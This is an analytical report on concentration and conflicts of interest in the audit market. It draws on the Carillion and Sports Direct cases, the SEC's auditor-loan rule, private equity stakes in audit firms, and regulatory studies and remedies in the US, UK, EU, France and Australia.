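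The 40 per cent is only an illustration, and two changes to the example make a large difference. First, if half of the conflicted firms resolve their conflicts before the tender, the chance of a conflict at each firm falls to 20 per cent. Second, conflicts at different firms may not be independent of one another. A large bank buys services from every firm, while a company that owns a few warehouses may buy hardly any. Suppose half of all companies are simple, with a 10 per cent chance of a conflict at each firm, and half are complex, with a 70 per cent chance. The average is still 40 per cent.

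| Eligible firms | 40% chance of conflict | After half the conflicts are cleaned | Half simple companies, half complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| One | 28.8% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| Two | 43.2% | 38.4% | 21.6% |
| Three | 21.6% | 51.2% | 37.8% |

Cleaning nearly eliminates the chance that a company has no eligible firm. Uneven conflicts almost triple that chance. Nearly all the companies left without an eligible firm are complex, and 34 per cent of complex companies have none. A company can also make conflicts offset each other by keeping one firm free of other work. If it always does that, its chance of having no eligible firm is zero, however many firms are conflicted on average.

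In the CMA's data on real tenders, a quarter of companies had fewer than three bidders, a better result than any of these columns shows. A conflict rate of about 9 per cent would produce that result if only three firms could bid, and a rate of about 24 per cent would produce it if the incumbent could bid too. The true rate is hard to determine, because some tenders included challengers and some firms didn't bid for reasons other than conflicts. But a rate of 40 per cent on the day of the tender is probably too high for the FTSE 350 as a whole, though it might be about right for the biggest banks and multinationals.

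### Carillion

Carillion built roads and hospitals and provided services such as school meals for the British government. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with £29 million in cash and liabilities of nearly £7 billion. The Official Receiver, the public official in charge of the liquidation, needed a large firm to help run it as "special manager", which is not an audit role. The Big Four were the obvious candidates, but all of them had worked on Carillion's affairs.

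*Carillion* (2018), a joint report by two House of Commons select committees, sets out most of these roles and what the firms earned. The £21 million figure for PwC comes from Frank Field, co-chair of one of the committees, as quoted in Global Construction Review.

| Firm | Role before the collapse | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | External auditor for 19 years | £29 million |
| Deloitte | Internal auditor, which checks a company's own controls for its board | Over £10 million |
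| EY | Adviser on rescuing the company in its last months | £10.8 million |
| PwC | Adviser at various times to Carillion, its pension schemes and the government | £21 million |

KPMG could hardly have run Carillion's liquidation, since its own audits were bound to come under scrutiny. Deloitte had advised the company on controls that failed, and EY had advised it on a failed rescue. That left PwC, which the court appointed. Construction Enquirer's *Carillion probe MPs call to break up Big Four* (2018) quotes the parliamentary committees' remark that "the oligopoly had become a monopoly and PwC could name its price".

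The committees called PwC the "least conflicted" firm. Field went further and said it was the only one of the four without a conflict, though he also complained that it had worked for all three sides. If the job had been an audit, PwC's earlier advice might well have ruled it out too. The Official Receiver seems to have accepted a weaker standard of independence because no large firm could meet a stronger one.

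It is harder to tell whether the lack of rivals raised the price, because there was no second quote to compare. Construction Enquirer's *Carillion liquidators set to earn 70m in fees* (2018) reported that PwC expected a fee of £50 million, out of total liquidation costs of £522 million. In conclusions reprinted in The Construction Index's *Carillion report* (2018), the committees criticised the court for setting no clear terms for PwC's pay, but accepted that the Official Receiver had needed to staff a very large liquidation quickly from an "extremely limited pool". Carillion had 43,000 employees and some 450 government contracts, and a firm new to its affairs might have cost more or taken longer.

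All four firms had taken on work for Carillion before anyone needed a special manager, and no rule required the company to keep one of them free. Each contract may have been reasonable when Carillion signed it. The shortage appeared only when something went wrong, which is when independence matters most.

### Sports Direct

The following year, the large retailer Sports Direct struggled to find an auditor at all. Grant Thornton had audited it since 2007. After a review of its clients, Grant Thornton gave notice on 13 August 2019 that it would not seek reappointment at the annual meeting on 11 September (Sports Direct, 2019). The company had just published its results late because of an unexpected tax demand of €674 million.

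BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that all of the Big Four had turned the job down, citing conflicts of interest. The company's own account is more complicated. Sports Direct's *Annual Report & Accounts 2019* (2019) contains a passage by its chief executive and main owner, Mike Ashley, about early talks with the four firms:

- Deloitte did the company's tax work and could not audit it at the same time.
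- KPMG cited conflicts with existing clients, which Ashley did not think insurmountable.
- EY was reluctant because it had run the administration of House of Fraser, the department store chain whose business Sports Direct had bought in August 2018.
- PwC had recently received widely publicised fines and, as Ashley understood it, was wary of the company's ownership.

So only Deloitte was clearly ineligible under the rules, and Sports Direct could have solved that by hiring another tax adviser. EY's position was more awkward than Ashley allowed, because as auditor it would have had to examine how Sports Direct accounted for a business that EY, as administrator, had been responsible for selling. PwC's objection had nothing to do with conflicts. Retail Gazette's *Sports Direct appoints new auditor, ending 6-week hunt* (2019) reports that all four firms were said to see the company as a risk to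 their reputations. Ashley's account gives only his side, and it was written before Grant Thornton resigned, while he still hoped to persuade one of the four. But it suggests that firms can cite a conflict of interest as a polite way to refuse a difficult client.

Auditors should be free to refuse clients. A firm that distrusts a client's management would be foolish to risk its reputation by vouching for the accounts, and a refusal can warn investors. But the more firms that conflicts of interest have already ruled out, the more damage each refusal does. If Sports Direct had had twenty suitable firms to choose from, PwC's reluctance would have been a minor nuisance.

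The annual meeting ended with no auditor in place. There was speculation that Sports Direct might be the first major UK company unable to appoint one, which could have forced the government to step in. On 23 October the company appointed RSM, as Reuters' *Sports Direct picks RSM UK Group as auditor* (2019) reported. RSM mostly audited private companies and smaller listed ones, and Sports Direct was its first FTSE 350 client, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *Sports Direct appoints RSM as new auditor*.

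A few months earlier, Ashley had written that a firm outside the Big Four would probably be unable to handle the audit in future, given the group's size and complexity. It had about 29,400 staff and operated in more than 20 countries. After Grant Thornton's resignation, the two companies said jointly that Sports Direct still aimed to hire a Big Four auditor in the longer term. Its choice of RSM suggests that some companies have more candidates than they think, though it does not show that RSM was as well equipped for the work as a larger firm.

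### The American rule on auditors' loans

Some ties between auditors and clients are so remote that strict rules against them disqualify auditors for no good reason. In 2000 the SEC adopted a rule that an accounting firm was not independent if it had a loan to or from anyone who owned more than 10 per cent of an audit client's shares. The concern was sensible, because a bank that lends to an audit firm and also owns much of the firm's client might use the loan to press for a favourable opinion.

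The rule worked badly for investment funds. Audit firms borrow, often from several banks at once, to pay staff before clients pay them. The rule counted a bank as an owner even if it merely held shares in its own name for customers. If the client was a fund, the rule also treated every other fund in the same group as part of the client. So if a bank lent to an audit firm and held 12 per cent of a bond fund for its customers, the firm was disqualified from auditing a share fund run by the same manager, even if the bank had no stake in the share fund and no vote in either. A shared lender can therefore link a verifier and a reporter that have no direct connection, and a shared AI vendor can do much the same.

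Counting the whole group made violations much more likely. Suppose a manager runs 100 funds, and for each fund there is an independent 2 per cent chance that one of the audit firm's lenders owns more than a tenth of it. The chance that at least one fund breaks the rule is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent, and one violation disqualifies the firm from auditing any of the 100. In 2018, 38 American fund managers each ran more than 100 funds.

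One audit firm told the funds of Fidelity, a large American fund manager, that it believed it could judge their accounts impartially but might not qualify as independent under the rule. A fund without a valid audit may have to stop selling shares or pay for a second audit. SEC staff replied to Fidelity's request in a letter, *Fidelity Management & Research Company* (2016), saying they would not recommend enforcement action if the funds kept using such auditors. The firm had to tell the funds' audit committees about the loans and conclude that it was still objective. The relief did not apply if the lender actually had a say over 10 per cent or more of the votes on a matter such as the choice of auditor.

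The letter was due to expire after 18 months. Before it did, the staff extended the relief indefinitely, as Dechert's *SEC Staff Extends Effectiveness of No-Action Relief on Auditor Independence* (2017) explains, and in 2019 the Commission changed the rule itself. It published its reasons in the SEC's *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships* (2019). The new rule

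- ignores lenders that hold shares only on behalf of others,
- asks whether a lender has significant influence over the client, instead of whether it owns more than 10 per cent,
- covers only owners that the auditor could identify through reasonable inquiry, and
- no longer treats other funds in the group as part of the client.

The SEC justified the change mainly by arguing that many of the banned ties could not affect an audit. It also worried that frequent harmless violations would distract audit committees from serious ones. But the shortage of auditors must have made the old rule more of a burden. The Big Four audited 86 per cent of the 12,577 American funds for which the SEC had data, and these funds held 98 per cent of the assets. A large fund group that lost its auditor would in practice have had only three other firms to choose from, each of which also had many lenders.

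The SEC said it could not estimate how many audits the old rule put at risk, because it lacked data on who lent to audit firms and who owned the funds. Its evidence came largely from audit firms, funds and companies, which all stood to gain from a looser rule. The new test leaves more to the judgement of the firms whose independence is in question, and the SEC acknowledged that an auditor who is not independent might pass it. But the old test could miss a lender that owned 9.9 per cent of a company and had strong reasons to interfere, so the change looks reasonable. The SEC hoped that fund managers would have more auditors to choose from, but expected little extra competition because so few firms did the work.

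### Private equity owners

Private equity has created another indirect tie. In 2024, Cinven, which buys and sells companies, bought a stake in Grant Thornton's UK firm. An investor that owns both an audit firm and one of its clients can profit from the audit fee and also from accounts that make the client look more valuable. This is a serious conflict, which the IESBA code calls a self-interest threat. A cautious audit committee at a company in the investor's portfolio would leave the firm off its list of candidates.

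Conflicts can also spread among companies that an investor owns. Under American rules in 2019, an audit client included any company under common control with it. If an investor controlled 20 companies, an audit firm that sold banned services to one of them could lose the chance to audit the other 19. Several groups that commented on the SEC's loan rule asked the SEC to exclude parts of private equity structures from the definition of a client. The SEC's exclusion covered sister funds and companies tied to a client only through those funds, and it applied only to loans.

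For listed companies, these deals may still add more candidates than they remove. Private equity gives challenger firms money for the staff and software they need to bid for larger audits, and many of the companies such investors own are unlisted. The deals help less if one investor buys stakes in several challengers, because a company in its portfolio could then lose all of them as candidates at once. The British tender data don't show whether the deals have added candidates overall, because they end six years before Cinven's purchase.

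## What did regulators find when they studied the audit market?

Official studies of the audit market since 2002 agree that a few firms dominate it, but differ on how much harm that does and what to do about it. In the United States, the GAO studied the market twice and proposed no remedy either time. British competition authorities also studied it twice. They first required companies to hold regular tenders, and later recommended that most large companies hire two auditors at once. The EU required companies to change auditors periodically, and Australia is considering whether to stop the auditors of its large companies from selling any other services.

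| Study | Main question | Main evidence | Conclusion | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 | Did the mergers harm competition? | Market shares, interviews, a simulation | Concentrated but apparently competitive | No remedy |
| US, 2008 | What has changed since 2003? | Surveys of companies and audit firms, fee data | Little choice for large companies, no clear effect on fees | No remedy |
| UK, 2013 | Does competition serve shareholders? | Companies' and auditors' records, surveys | Companies rarely switch, and auditors try too hard to please managers | A tender every ten years |
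| EU, 2014 | How can auditors be more independent? | Consultation after the financial crisis | Long tenures and other services threaten independence | Rotation, banned services, a fee cap |
| UK, 2019 | Why do so many audits fall short? | Tender files, firms' finances, inspection results | Four weaknesses that reinforce one another | Joint audit, operational separation, closer oversight |
| Australia, 2026 | How can large firms be held to account? | Inquiries, submissions, market data | The current rules leave gaps | 17 options, including a split between audit and consulting |

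### Why the GAO advised waiting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and restricted what auditors could sell to their clients, also required the GAO's 2003 study. That study came too soon to assess a market of four firms. Its follow-up, the GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), could draw on several years of experience.

The GAO surveyed 595 listed companies, chosen at random from more than 6,000, and received 406 usable responses. It reported a response rate of 73 per cent, presumably after excluding ineligible companies. It also surveyed all 434 American accounting firms that audited at least one listed company, and 58 per cent replied. It interviewed the Big Four separately.

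Among large companies, 82 per cent saw three or fewer firms as possible auditors, and about 60 per cent thought competition was insufficient. The margin of error was up to 12 percentage points. By contrast, about three quarters of the smallest companies thought they had enough choice. Firms outside the Big Four audited almost 80 per cent of companies with revenue below $100 million, while the Big Four audited 98 per cent of those with revenue above $1 billion.

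Yet the GAO concluded that the market needed no immediate action, because the lack of choice did not seem to have harmed companies much. Fees had risen sharply, but the GAO used a statistical model and attributed the recent increases to factors other than concentration. Many of the people it surveyed and interviewed thought audits had improved. Some large companies had also made sure that at least one other firm would be eligible to audit them. The SEC, the PCAOB and the Justice Department were prepared to step in if another big firm failed or merged.

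The GAO also reviewed proposals to break up the largest firms, force companies to rotate auditors, cap auditors' legal liability, let outsiders invest in audit firms and set up a shared office of technical experts for smaller firms. It found that the proposals had significant disadvantages, and it did not expect smaller firms to grow enough to change the market for large audits. If KPMG were split in half, each new firm might lack the specialists and foreign offices that a multinational needs. Forced rotation would remove one candidate for a company that has only three. An office of experts could answer hard accounting questions but would not give a small firm staff in forty countries.

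The GAO's case for waiting was stronger on price than on quality, because a company knows what it pays for an audit but is a poor judge of whether the auditor was sceptical enough. A finance director may call an audit excellent because it was thorough or because it caused no trouble.

### Tenders, rotation and fee caps

In 2013 Britain's Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, focused on how rarely companies changed auditors. It found that 31 per cent of FTSE 100 companies had kept the same auditor for more than 20 years, and 67 per cent for more than ten. Executives were reluctant to switch because a new auditor takes up a lot of their time, and without a tender they could not easily compare their current auditor with its rivals. The commission also thought that auditors competed to satisfy executives when they should have been serving shareholders.

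It required FTSE 350 companies to hold a tender at least every ten years, after first considering five. It also said that only the audit committee should negotiate the audit fee, and it banned bank loan clauses that required borrowers to use a Big Four auditor. But it rejected mandatory rotation and joint audits. It expected regular bidding and better information to be enough, which was reasonable if the main problem was inertia.

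The EU adopted stricter rules in 2014, after a financial crisis in which banks failed soon after auditors had approved their accounts. The European Commission had proposed making most companies change auditors every six years and banning the largest audit firms from selling any other services. National governments and the European Parliament weakened both proposals. The final rules, which have applied since June 2016, limit an auditor to ten years with the same public interest entity. A country can extend this to 20 years if the company holds a tender, or to 24 if it uses joint auditors. An auditor that reaches the limit must wait four years before auditing that company again.

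The same reform introduced the ban on certain services and the 70 per cent cap on the rest. Under the cap, a company that paid £4 million, £4.5 million and £5 million for its last three audits could buy up to £3.15 million of permitted services from its auditor this year. If one client provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must also tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. A £40 million audit, about the average for the ten largest in the FTSE 350, would exceed that share at any firm with total fees below about £267 million.

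Rotation addresses the familiarity threat, the bans on services mostly address self-review, and the two fee limits address self-interest. None of these measures creates a new audit firm able to audit a multinational. Rotation could help challengers by forcing more audits onto the market, but the CMA found a few years later that rotation and the limits on other services could also leave companies with fewer eligible bidders.

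The United States never adopted mandatory rotation. In a separate study in late 2003, the GAO doubted that it was the most efficient way to make auditors more independent, because of its cost and the loss of the auditor's knowledge of the client. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011 and later dropped it.

### The CMA's diagnosis

After Carillion collapsed, the British government asked the CMA to "be ambitious in its thinking" and to move quickly. The CMA noted that a parliamentary inquiry had traced calls for audit reform back to the 1930s, and that a House of Lords committee had described the defence of bank auditors after the financial crisis as "disconcertingly complacent". The CMA also had years of FRC inspection results, which it said showed widespread shortcomings.

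It blamed four features of the market:

- Companies select their own auditors, and audit committees only partly correct for this.
- Large companies have little choice of auditor.
- The market might not cope if one of the four failed.
- Most audits of large companies take place inside firms whose main business is something else.

The last of these concerns the firm as a whole more than any single client. A Big Four firm can obey every rule about what it sells to its audit clients and still reward partners for being helpful when it should reward scepticism. Audit partners who share in consulting profits have a reason to care about the consulting business, and an audit practice must compete for money and staff with divisions that often earn more.

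The four problems also make one another worse. New audit firms would do little good if companies hired the most agreeable one, and a demanding audit committee has little power if only two firms can take the job. The CMA therefore proposed changes to several parts of the market at once and admitted there was no simple answer.

### The four recommendations

The CMA wanted audit committees to keep choosing the auditor, but under a regulator that would set minimum standards for choosing and supervising auditors and check whether committees met them. If a committee fell short, the regulator could send an observer to its meetings, reprimand it publicly or write to the shareholders. This would give committee members a reason to worry about a weak audit before it led to a scandal.

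The most radical recommendation was mandatory joint audit, which would require most FTSE 350 companies to appoint two firms, at least one of them a challenger. The firms would divide the audit, review each other's work, sign a single opinion and share liability for it. Because each firm could be sued for the other's mistakes, each would have a reason to look for them. The challenger would gain experience of large clients, which the CMA saw as the main thing it lacked, and might eventually be able to do such audits alone. If it audited only a few subsidiaries and left the Big Four firm to sign the opinion, it would have less responsibility and get less credit.

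The largest and most complex companies would be exempt at first, and so would any company that chose a challenger as its only auditor. For exempt companies, the regulator could commission another firm to review the audit while it was still under way. Unlike an ordinary inspection, which comes too late, such a review can get a mistake corrected before investors see the accounts.

Challenger firms would have needed far more staff to carry out joint audits, as they had only about ten FTSE 350 audits between them at the time. If the regulator had exempted 100 companies and all the rest had appointed joint auditors, the five challengers the CMA named (BDO, Crowe, Grant Thornton, Mazars and RSM) would have had to take on an average of 50 audits each. The CMA therefore wanted to phase in the requirement. It also recommended measures to limit the damage if a Big Four firm got into trouble, because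 new competitors would take years to grow.

The third recommendation was operational separation. Each Big Four firm would remain a single firm, but its audit practice would have its own chief executive, board and accounts. Audit partners would no longer share in the rest of the firm's profits, and their pay and promotion would depend on audit quality. Auditors could still use the firm's tax or valuation specialists, but the audit practice would have to pay a proper price for their time. Separate accounts would also show whether the firm was using consulting profits to subsidise cheap audits, a practice that would make it harder for audit-only rivals to compete.

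Finally, the CMA recommended that the regulator review these measures after five years. If they had not worked by then, the government could consider stronger ones, including full separation of audit from consulting or an independent body to appoint auditors.

### The objections, and why the CMA did not propose a break-up

The Big Four argued that joint audits would cost more, because two firms would have to learn the same business, and that problems could go unnoticed where one firm's work stopped and the other's began. They also doubted that challenger firms were ready. The CMA accepted that costs would rise but thought better audits and a stronger market were worth it. It proposed that the two firms share liability and review each other's work to reduce the risk of gaps, and that joint audits start with simpler companies to address the doubts about challengers.

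The firms' concern about gaps was reasonable, because two auditors could each assume that the other had checked a transaction, and sharing the liability only determines who pays afterwards. Mutual review should catch many such cases if it is done properly, but a challenger might hesitate to criticise a much larger partner. The firms' argument about capability was weaker. Challengers cannot gain the experience they lack until they are given the work, so the argument would justify leaving the market alone forever.

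The Big Four also defended the multidisciplinary firm. Auditing a bank or an insurer requires people who understand derivatives, pensions, tax and computer systems, and the firms said a varied business helps them recruit such people. The CMA agreed that auditors need specialists but said auditors could still use them under operational separation.

The CMA did not recommend fully separating audit from consulting, although a committee of MPs had urged it to aim for that two weeks earlier. It thought operational separation could achieve many of the same benefits with less cost and risk. The British firms belong to international networks, which would have remained multidisciplinary elsewhere even if Britain had split its own firms, so a British audit-only firm might have lost access to colleagues abroad. Full separation would also have left the market with four large audit firms. To create eight,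 Britain would have had to break up the audit practices themselves, and the resulting firms might have been too small for the largest clients.

The CMA could have opened a full market investigation, after which it could have imposed remedies itself. Instead, it made recommendations to the government, arguing that ministers could consider the whole system together and that the sector could move ahead without delay. The first argument was sound, since other reviews were examining the regulator and the purpose of audits. The second depended on ministers acting quickly, because most of the plan needed new legislation.

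### Australia's options in 2026

Australian companies have even fewer formal obligations to look for a new auditor. They do not have to hold tenders, and they can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, although individual lead auditors must rotate. In 2022 the Big Four audited about 96 per cent of the 200 largest listed companies. The companies had kept the same auditor for 13.2 years on average, and one had kept its auditor for 58. These figures are in the Australian Treasury's *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026), a list of possible reforms published at the start of July.

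Scandals, rather than concentration, prompted the paper. In 2023 it emerged that PwC had used confidential information about government tax policy to win clients, and the government asked the Treasury to review the whole sector. A parliamentary inquiry made 40 recommendations in late 2024. Brownlee (2024), in *Consulting inquiry hands down final recommendations*, reported that these included a limit of 400 partners per accounting firm and a ban on large firms selling both audit and other services to the same client. The Australian Government (2026) merely "noted" 30 of the 40 in its response, published in February. Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, reported that whistleblowers then accused KPMG of sharing confidential company information in bids for audit work.

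Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino launched the options paper with a statement, the Australian Treasury's *Strengthening integrity in audit, accounting and consulting firms* (2026), which described the behaviour of some large firms as "not fair and honest". The paper contains 17 options, none of which the government has approved. Three of them deal directly with the mix of audit and other work:

| Option | What would change | Possible drawback |
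|---|---|---|
| Ban on other services for audit clients | A company could buy little or nothing except audits from its auditor | Firms might bid for fewer audits |
| Operational separation | The audit practice would have its own chief executive, chair, board and published accounts | Commercial pressure from the rest of the firm would remain |
| Structural separation | Companies that must publish audited accounts could hire only audit-only firms, with limited exceptions | Auditors could lose access to specialists and depend more on a few large clients |

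The third option is the "break-up" in the headlines. It would separate the Big Four's auditors from their consultants, leaving four large audit firms. Companies could still have more choice, because an audit-only firm has no tax or consulting contracts that might disqualify it. All four could then compete for a client that only two can audit now. Banning firms from selling other services to their audit clients could instead reduce choice, because a firm would have to give up more consulting work to take on an audit. The Treasury expects other firms to pick up the consulting work and thinks audit-only firms might become more competitive.

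Splitting the firms would also be a big change for the auditors. In 2025 audits brought in only about 20 per cent of revenue, on average, at the four largest firms in Australia. The firms told the Treasury that internal barriers prevent conflicts of interest and that knowledge from tax work helps their auditors. Some critics replied that the second claim undermines the first. The criticism is fair if the knowledge is about a particular client, but less so if it is general tax expertise.

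Other options would require companies to hold a tender every ten years and change audit firms every 20, much as Britain does. The Treasury suggests a company might be able to keep its auditor longer if it explained why. The paper says that US law bans the PCAOB from requiring rotation, but the bill it cites passed only the House of Representatives.

The paper gives more space to holding firms accountable. Most large Australian audit firms are partnerships, and the Treasury says the law cannot meaningfully punish a partnership for decisions that lead to poor audits. It suggests requiring large companies to hire only firms licensed by the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). It also suggests lowering the current limit of 1,000 partners, reasoning that partners in a smaller firm can monitor one another more closely. The paper mentions the 400-partner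 limit for law firms as a guide but does not settle on a number. A much lower limit could leave a firm too small to audit a large bank, which would reduce the choice that tendering is supposed to increase.

Reactions were mixed. EY's regional chief executive said his firm supported many of the options, and the challenger firm BDO (2026) backed "proportionate increased regulation". The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2026) supported several of the governance reforms in principle but warned against broad structural changes. In its submission, KPMG opposed mandatory structural separation (Santhebennur, 2026, *Structural separation an 'untenable' risk to audit quality*).

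The Australian government has so far taken only a modest step. In mid-July it told ASIC to strengthen its approach to accounting and auditing, without saying how, and indicated that a structural split remained possible (Umesh, *Australia plans tougher measures for Big Four accounting firms*, 2026). By September, after parliamentary hearings on KPMG, lawmakers were demanding an overhaul (Accounting Today, *KPMG scandal fires up Australian lawmakers to demand audit shakeup*, 2026). The Australian Treasury (2026) says on its consultation page that comments closed on 12 August and will inform the government's decision, but the page still listed no outcome in late November.

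### Why similar facts led to different advice

The GAO and the CMA both found that large companies had few auditors to choose from, but they judged the consequences by different standards. The GAO looked for harm to the companies that buy audits, mainly higher fees, and asked market participants about quality. The CMA put little weight on companies' satisfaction, because audits exist for investors, who do not choose the auditor. It relied more on inspectors, who had read the audit files and could find faults in an audit that executives were happy with.

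The GAO and the CMA also differed over what to do when the evidence is incomplete. The GAO saw no serious harm and thought several remedies were flawed, so it preferred to wait. The CMA thought every remedy involved trade-offs, but that the market showed "no signs of self-correcting". By 2019 Britain had already tried regular tenders and mandatory rotation, and the Big Four still did almost all the large audits. The GAO wrote when the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms were only a few years old, so it had more reason to wait and see whether existing measures would work.

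Australia's advice differs partly because its scandals were different. Carillion's collapse raised the question of whether its auditor had challenged the company's figures. In the PwC affair, the firm used confidential government information to win clients, and more competition for audits would not obviously have prevented that. So the Australian Treasury concentrates on licences, penalties and how firms govern themselves, and leaves competition until the last chapter.

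The Treasury is also less worried than the CMA about losing a large firm. It says in its paper that the audit sector is systemically important but individual firms are not, because their people could move elsewhere. But the largest companies would still have one fewer firm to choose from. A regulator that overlooks this will more readily threaten to revoke a firm's licence, and may regret the threat if it has to carry it out.

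## Have the remedies reduced concentration or conflicts?

Britain has tried more of these remedies than the United States or Australia, so it is the most useful guide to whether they work. Its large companies must now change auditor periodically, auditors can sell them few other services, and the Big Four manage their audit practices separately from the rest of their business. Yet the Big Four earned 98 per cent of FTSE 350 audit fees in 2024, down from 99 per cent in 2020.

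### Rotation and tendering

Before the reforms, nearly a third of FTSE 100 companies had kept the same auditor for more than 20 years. The law no longer allows that, so rotation has achieved its most direct aim. But companies have mostly switched from one Big Four firm to another. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 did so, up from 12 such moves in 2023. The FRC counted no moves from the Big Four to a challenger in either year. The FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2024 Update* (2024), which used a different data source, lists 23 changes for 2023, 20 of them within the Big Four. Few companies are due to switch in any one year, so the FRC advises caution about the trend.

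Between 2020 and 2024, companies moved from one Big Four firm to another 95 times, or 19 times a year. If each of the 350 companies in the index changed auditor once every 20 years, there would be 17.5 changes a year. The comparison is rough, because companies enter and leave the index and some moves involved challenger firms, but it suggests that companies switch not much more often than the law requires.

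The CMA found that rotation and the conflict rules eased some old problems but reduced choice. The FRC later accepted, in its 2024 update, that mandatory tendering and rotation can sometimes restrict choice.

Rotation can also create new conflicts. Suppose PwC has to give up a company's audit, and KPMG, which does the company's tax work, wins it. KPMG must stop the tax work, and PwC, now free to sell tax advice, is an obvious replacement. If the company wants PwC back as its auditor ten years later, PwC may be in the middle of a tax project for it. The company can avoid this by giving the tax work to a firm it would never want as its auditor, but it has to plan a decade ahead.

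### Banned services and the fee cap

The 70 per cent cap on other services has probably mattered less than the bans. Since 2020, the FRC's ethical standard has allowed auditors of public interest entities to sell those clients only the services on a permitted list, most of them closely related to the audit. With so little else to sell, an auditor is unlikely to reach the cap.

These limits apply only to the current auditor. The other three firms can still sell the company tax advice or consulting that disqualifies them from the next tender. In December 2025 the FRC was still urging companies to manage their relationships with audit firms so that non-audit work did not limit their choice of auditor.

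Auditors don't always follow the rules either. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reported ethics or independence problems in 36 per cent of the inspections that covered the subject, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. The published counts imply about five inspections out of 14, and eight out of 15 the year before, so the improvement could be chance. The review also reported weaknesses in how four of the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, Forvis Mazars and PwC) managed ethical requirements. These findings show that even large firms have trouble keeping track of their conflicts, but they don't establish that any auditor favoured its client.

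### Where the challengers gained

Challengers have gained many clients since 2020, but few large ones.

| Measure | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers' share of public interest entity audits | 22% | 40% |
| Challengers' share of FTSE 350 audits | 6% | 13% |
| Challengers' share of FTSE 350 audit fees | 1% | 2% |
| Audit firms with at least one FTSE 250 client | 8 | 11 |

In 2024 the Big Four still earned 91 per cent of the fees from public interest entities, slightly more than in 2023, even though the first row seems to show a big change in the market. Dividing each group's share of fees by its share of audits shows that the average Big Four fee was nearly seven times the average challenger fee.

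IR Impact's *Big four accounting firms maintain hold on FTSE 100, finds FRC data* (2021) reported that firms outside the Big Four had increased their share of FTSE 250 audits from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent in a year, while the Big Four still audited the whole FTSE 100. The smaller firms' share of FTSE 350 audits reached 13 per cent in 2023 and has stayed there since.

The FRC (2025) says its initiatives helped challengers increase their share of public interest entity audits. The initiatives may have helped, but the Big Four had been shedding smaller clients for much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years (Correct)* (2026) cites Adviser Rankings figures showing that the Big Four lost more than half of their UK-listed audit clients in two decades, while the market value of the companies they audited more than doubled. BDO rose from sixth to second by number of clients,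 ahead of EY. *Big Four’s AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes the Big Four's retreat from AIM, London's junior stock market, as intentional.

Many of the challengers' new clients were therefore probably ones that a Big Four firm was happy to lose. The challengers still help these companies, which might otherwise have struggled to find an auditor, but they do little for a bank or a multinational that will consider only the Big Four. Demand may also have changed. AB magazine's *Fingers in pies* quotes someone who thinks the market has become more receptive to challengers in the past few years.

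The number of firms in the wider market has also fallen. The FRC contacted 41 firms that audit public interest entities for its annual survey one year and 34 the next, according to its *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2025* (2025). *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026) puts the number at 33. In 2024 only 16 firms did more than ten such audits, although that was two more than in 2023.

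The FRC does not expect a fifth large firm to emerge soon. In its 2024 update, the FRC said it was not aiming to create a "Big Five" and that it would take the next eight firms combined to match the audit fees EY earned from public interest entities. It also found no significant change in the supply of audits since the CMA's study.

### The quality gap

Moving more audits to challengers would be easier to defend if their inspection results were better. In 2025/26, the FRC judged that at least 89 per cent of the audits it inspected at each Big Four firm needed no more than limited improvements. At BDO the figure was 50 per cent, the same as the year before, and the FRC called its level of recurring findings "unacceptable". BDO has one of the weaker records, yet it is the challenger that has gained most in the FTSE 250, where it has more than half of the mid-sized firms' clients.

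Among firms outside the largest six, six of the 13 audits inspected in 2025/26 (46 per cent) reached that standard, up from 22 per cent in 2021/22. But the sample is small, and the firms inspected vary from year to year.

Selection of unusually risky audits does not seem to explain BDO's results, because inspectors also sampled lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality. The complexity of the work probably matters more. When the professional bodies inspected audits of private companies, charities and similar organisations, they rated 92 per cent of those by firms outside the largest six as good or generally acceptable. So these firms seem to do simple audits well but struggle with the harder ones they would have to take on to weaken the Big Four's position.

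The FRC offers smaller firms help through its Scalebox programme, in which 11 firms had taken part by July 2024. Under a newer part of the scheme, firms that invest in their quality systems may face fewer formal inspections and lighter supervision in 2026 and 2027. This makes some sense, because a small firm can spend the time on training and better methods. But fewer inspections will also reduce the objective evidence about challenger firms, which audit committees already complain is scarce.

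### Joint audit in France

The CMA proposed joint audits to address challengers' lack of experience. France has required joint audits, with two auditors, for listed companies since 1966 and for all companies that publish consolidated accounts since 1984.

The system has helped at least one challenger. Mazars (now Forvis Mazars), which began in France, has audited some of the country's largest companies alongside a Big Four firm, while challengers in Britain have seldom audited comparable companies. However, French law does not require either auditor to be a challenger, and many of the largest companies appoint two Big Four firms. A company that insists on two Big Four auditors needs two of the four to be free of conflicts at every appointment. If both auditors had to leave at once, only the other two could replace them.

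The evidence on the cost of joint audits is fairly unfavourable. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye, Pong and Schatt, 2016) compared listed companies in France with those in Britain and Italy, and found that the French companies paid higher audit fees with no corresponding gain in the quality of their accounts. Law, litigation and wages also affect fees, which makes comparisons between countries difficult, but the Big Four had predicted higher costs and the CMA had accepted the point.

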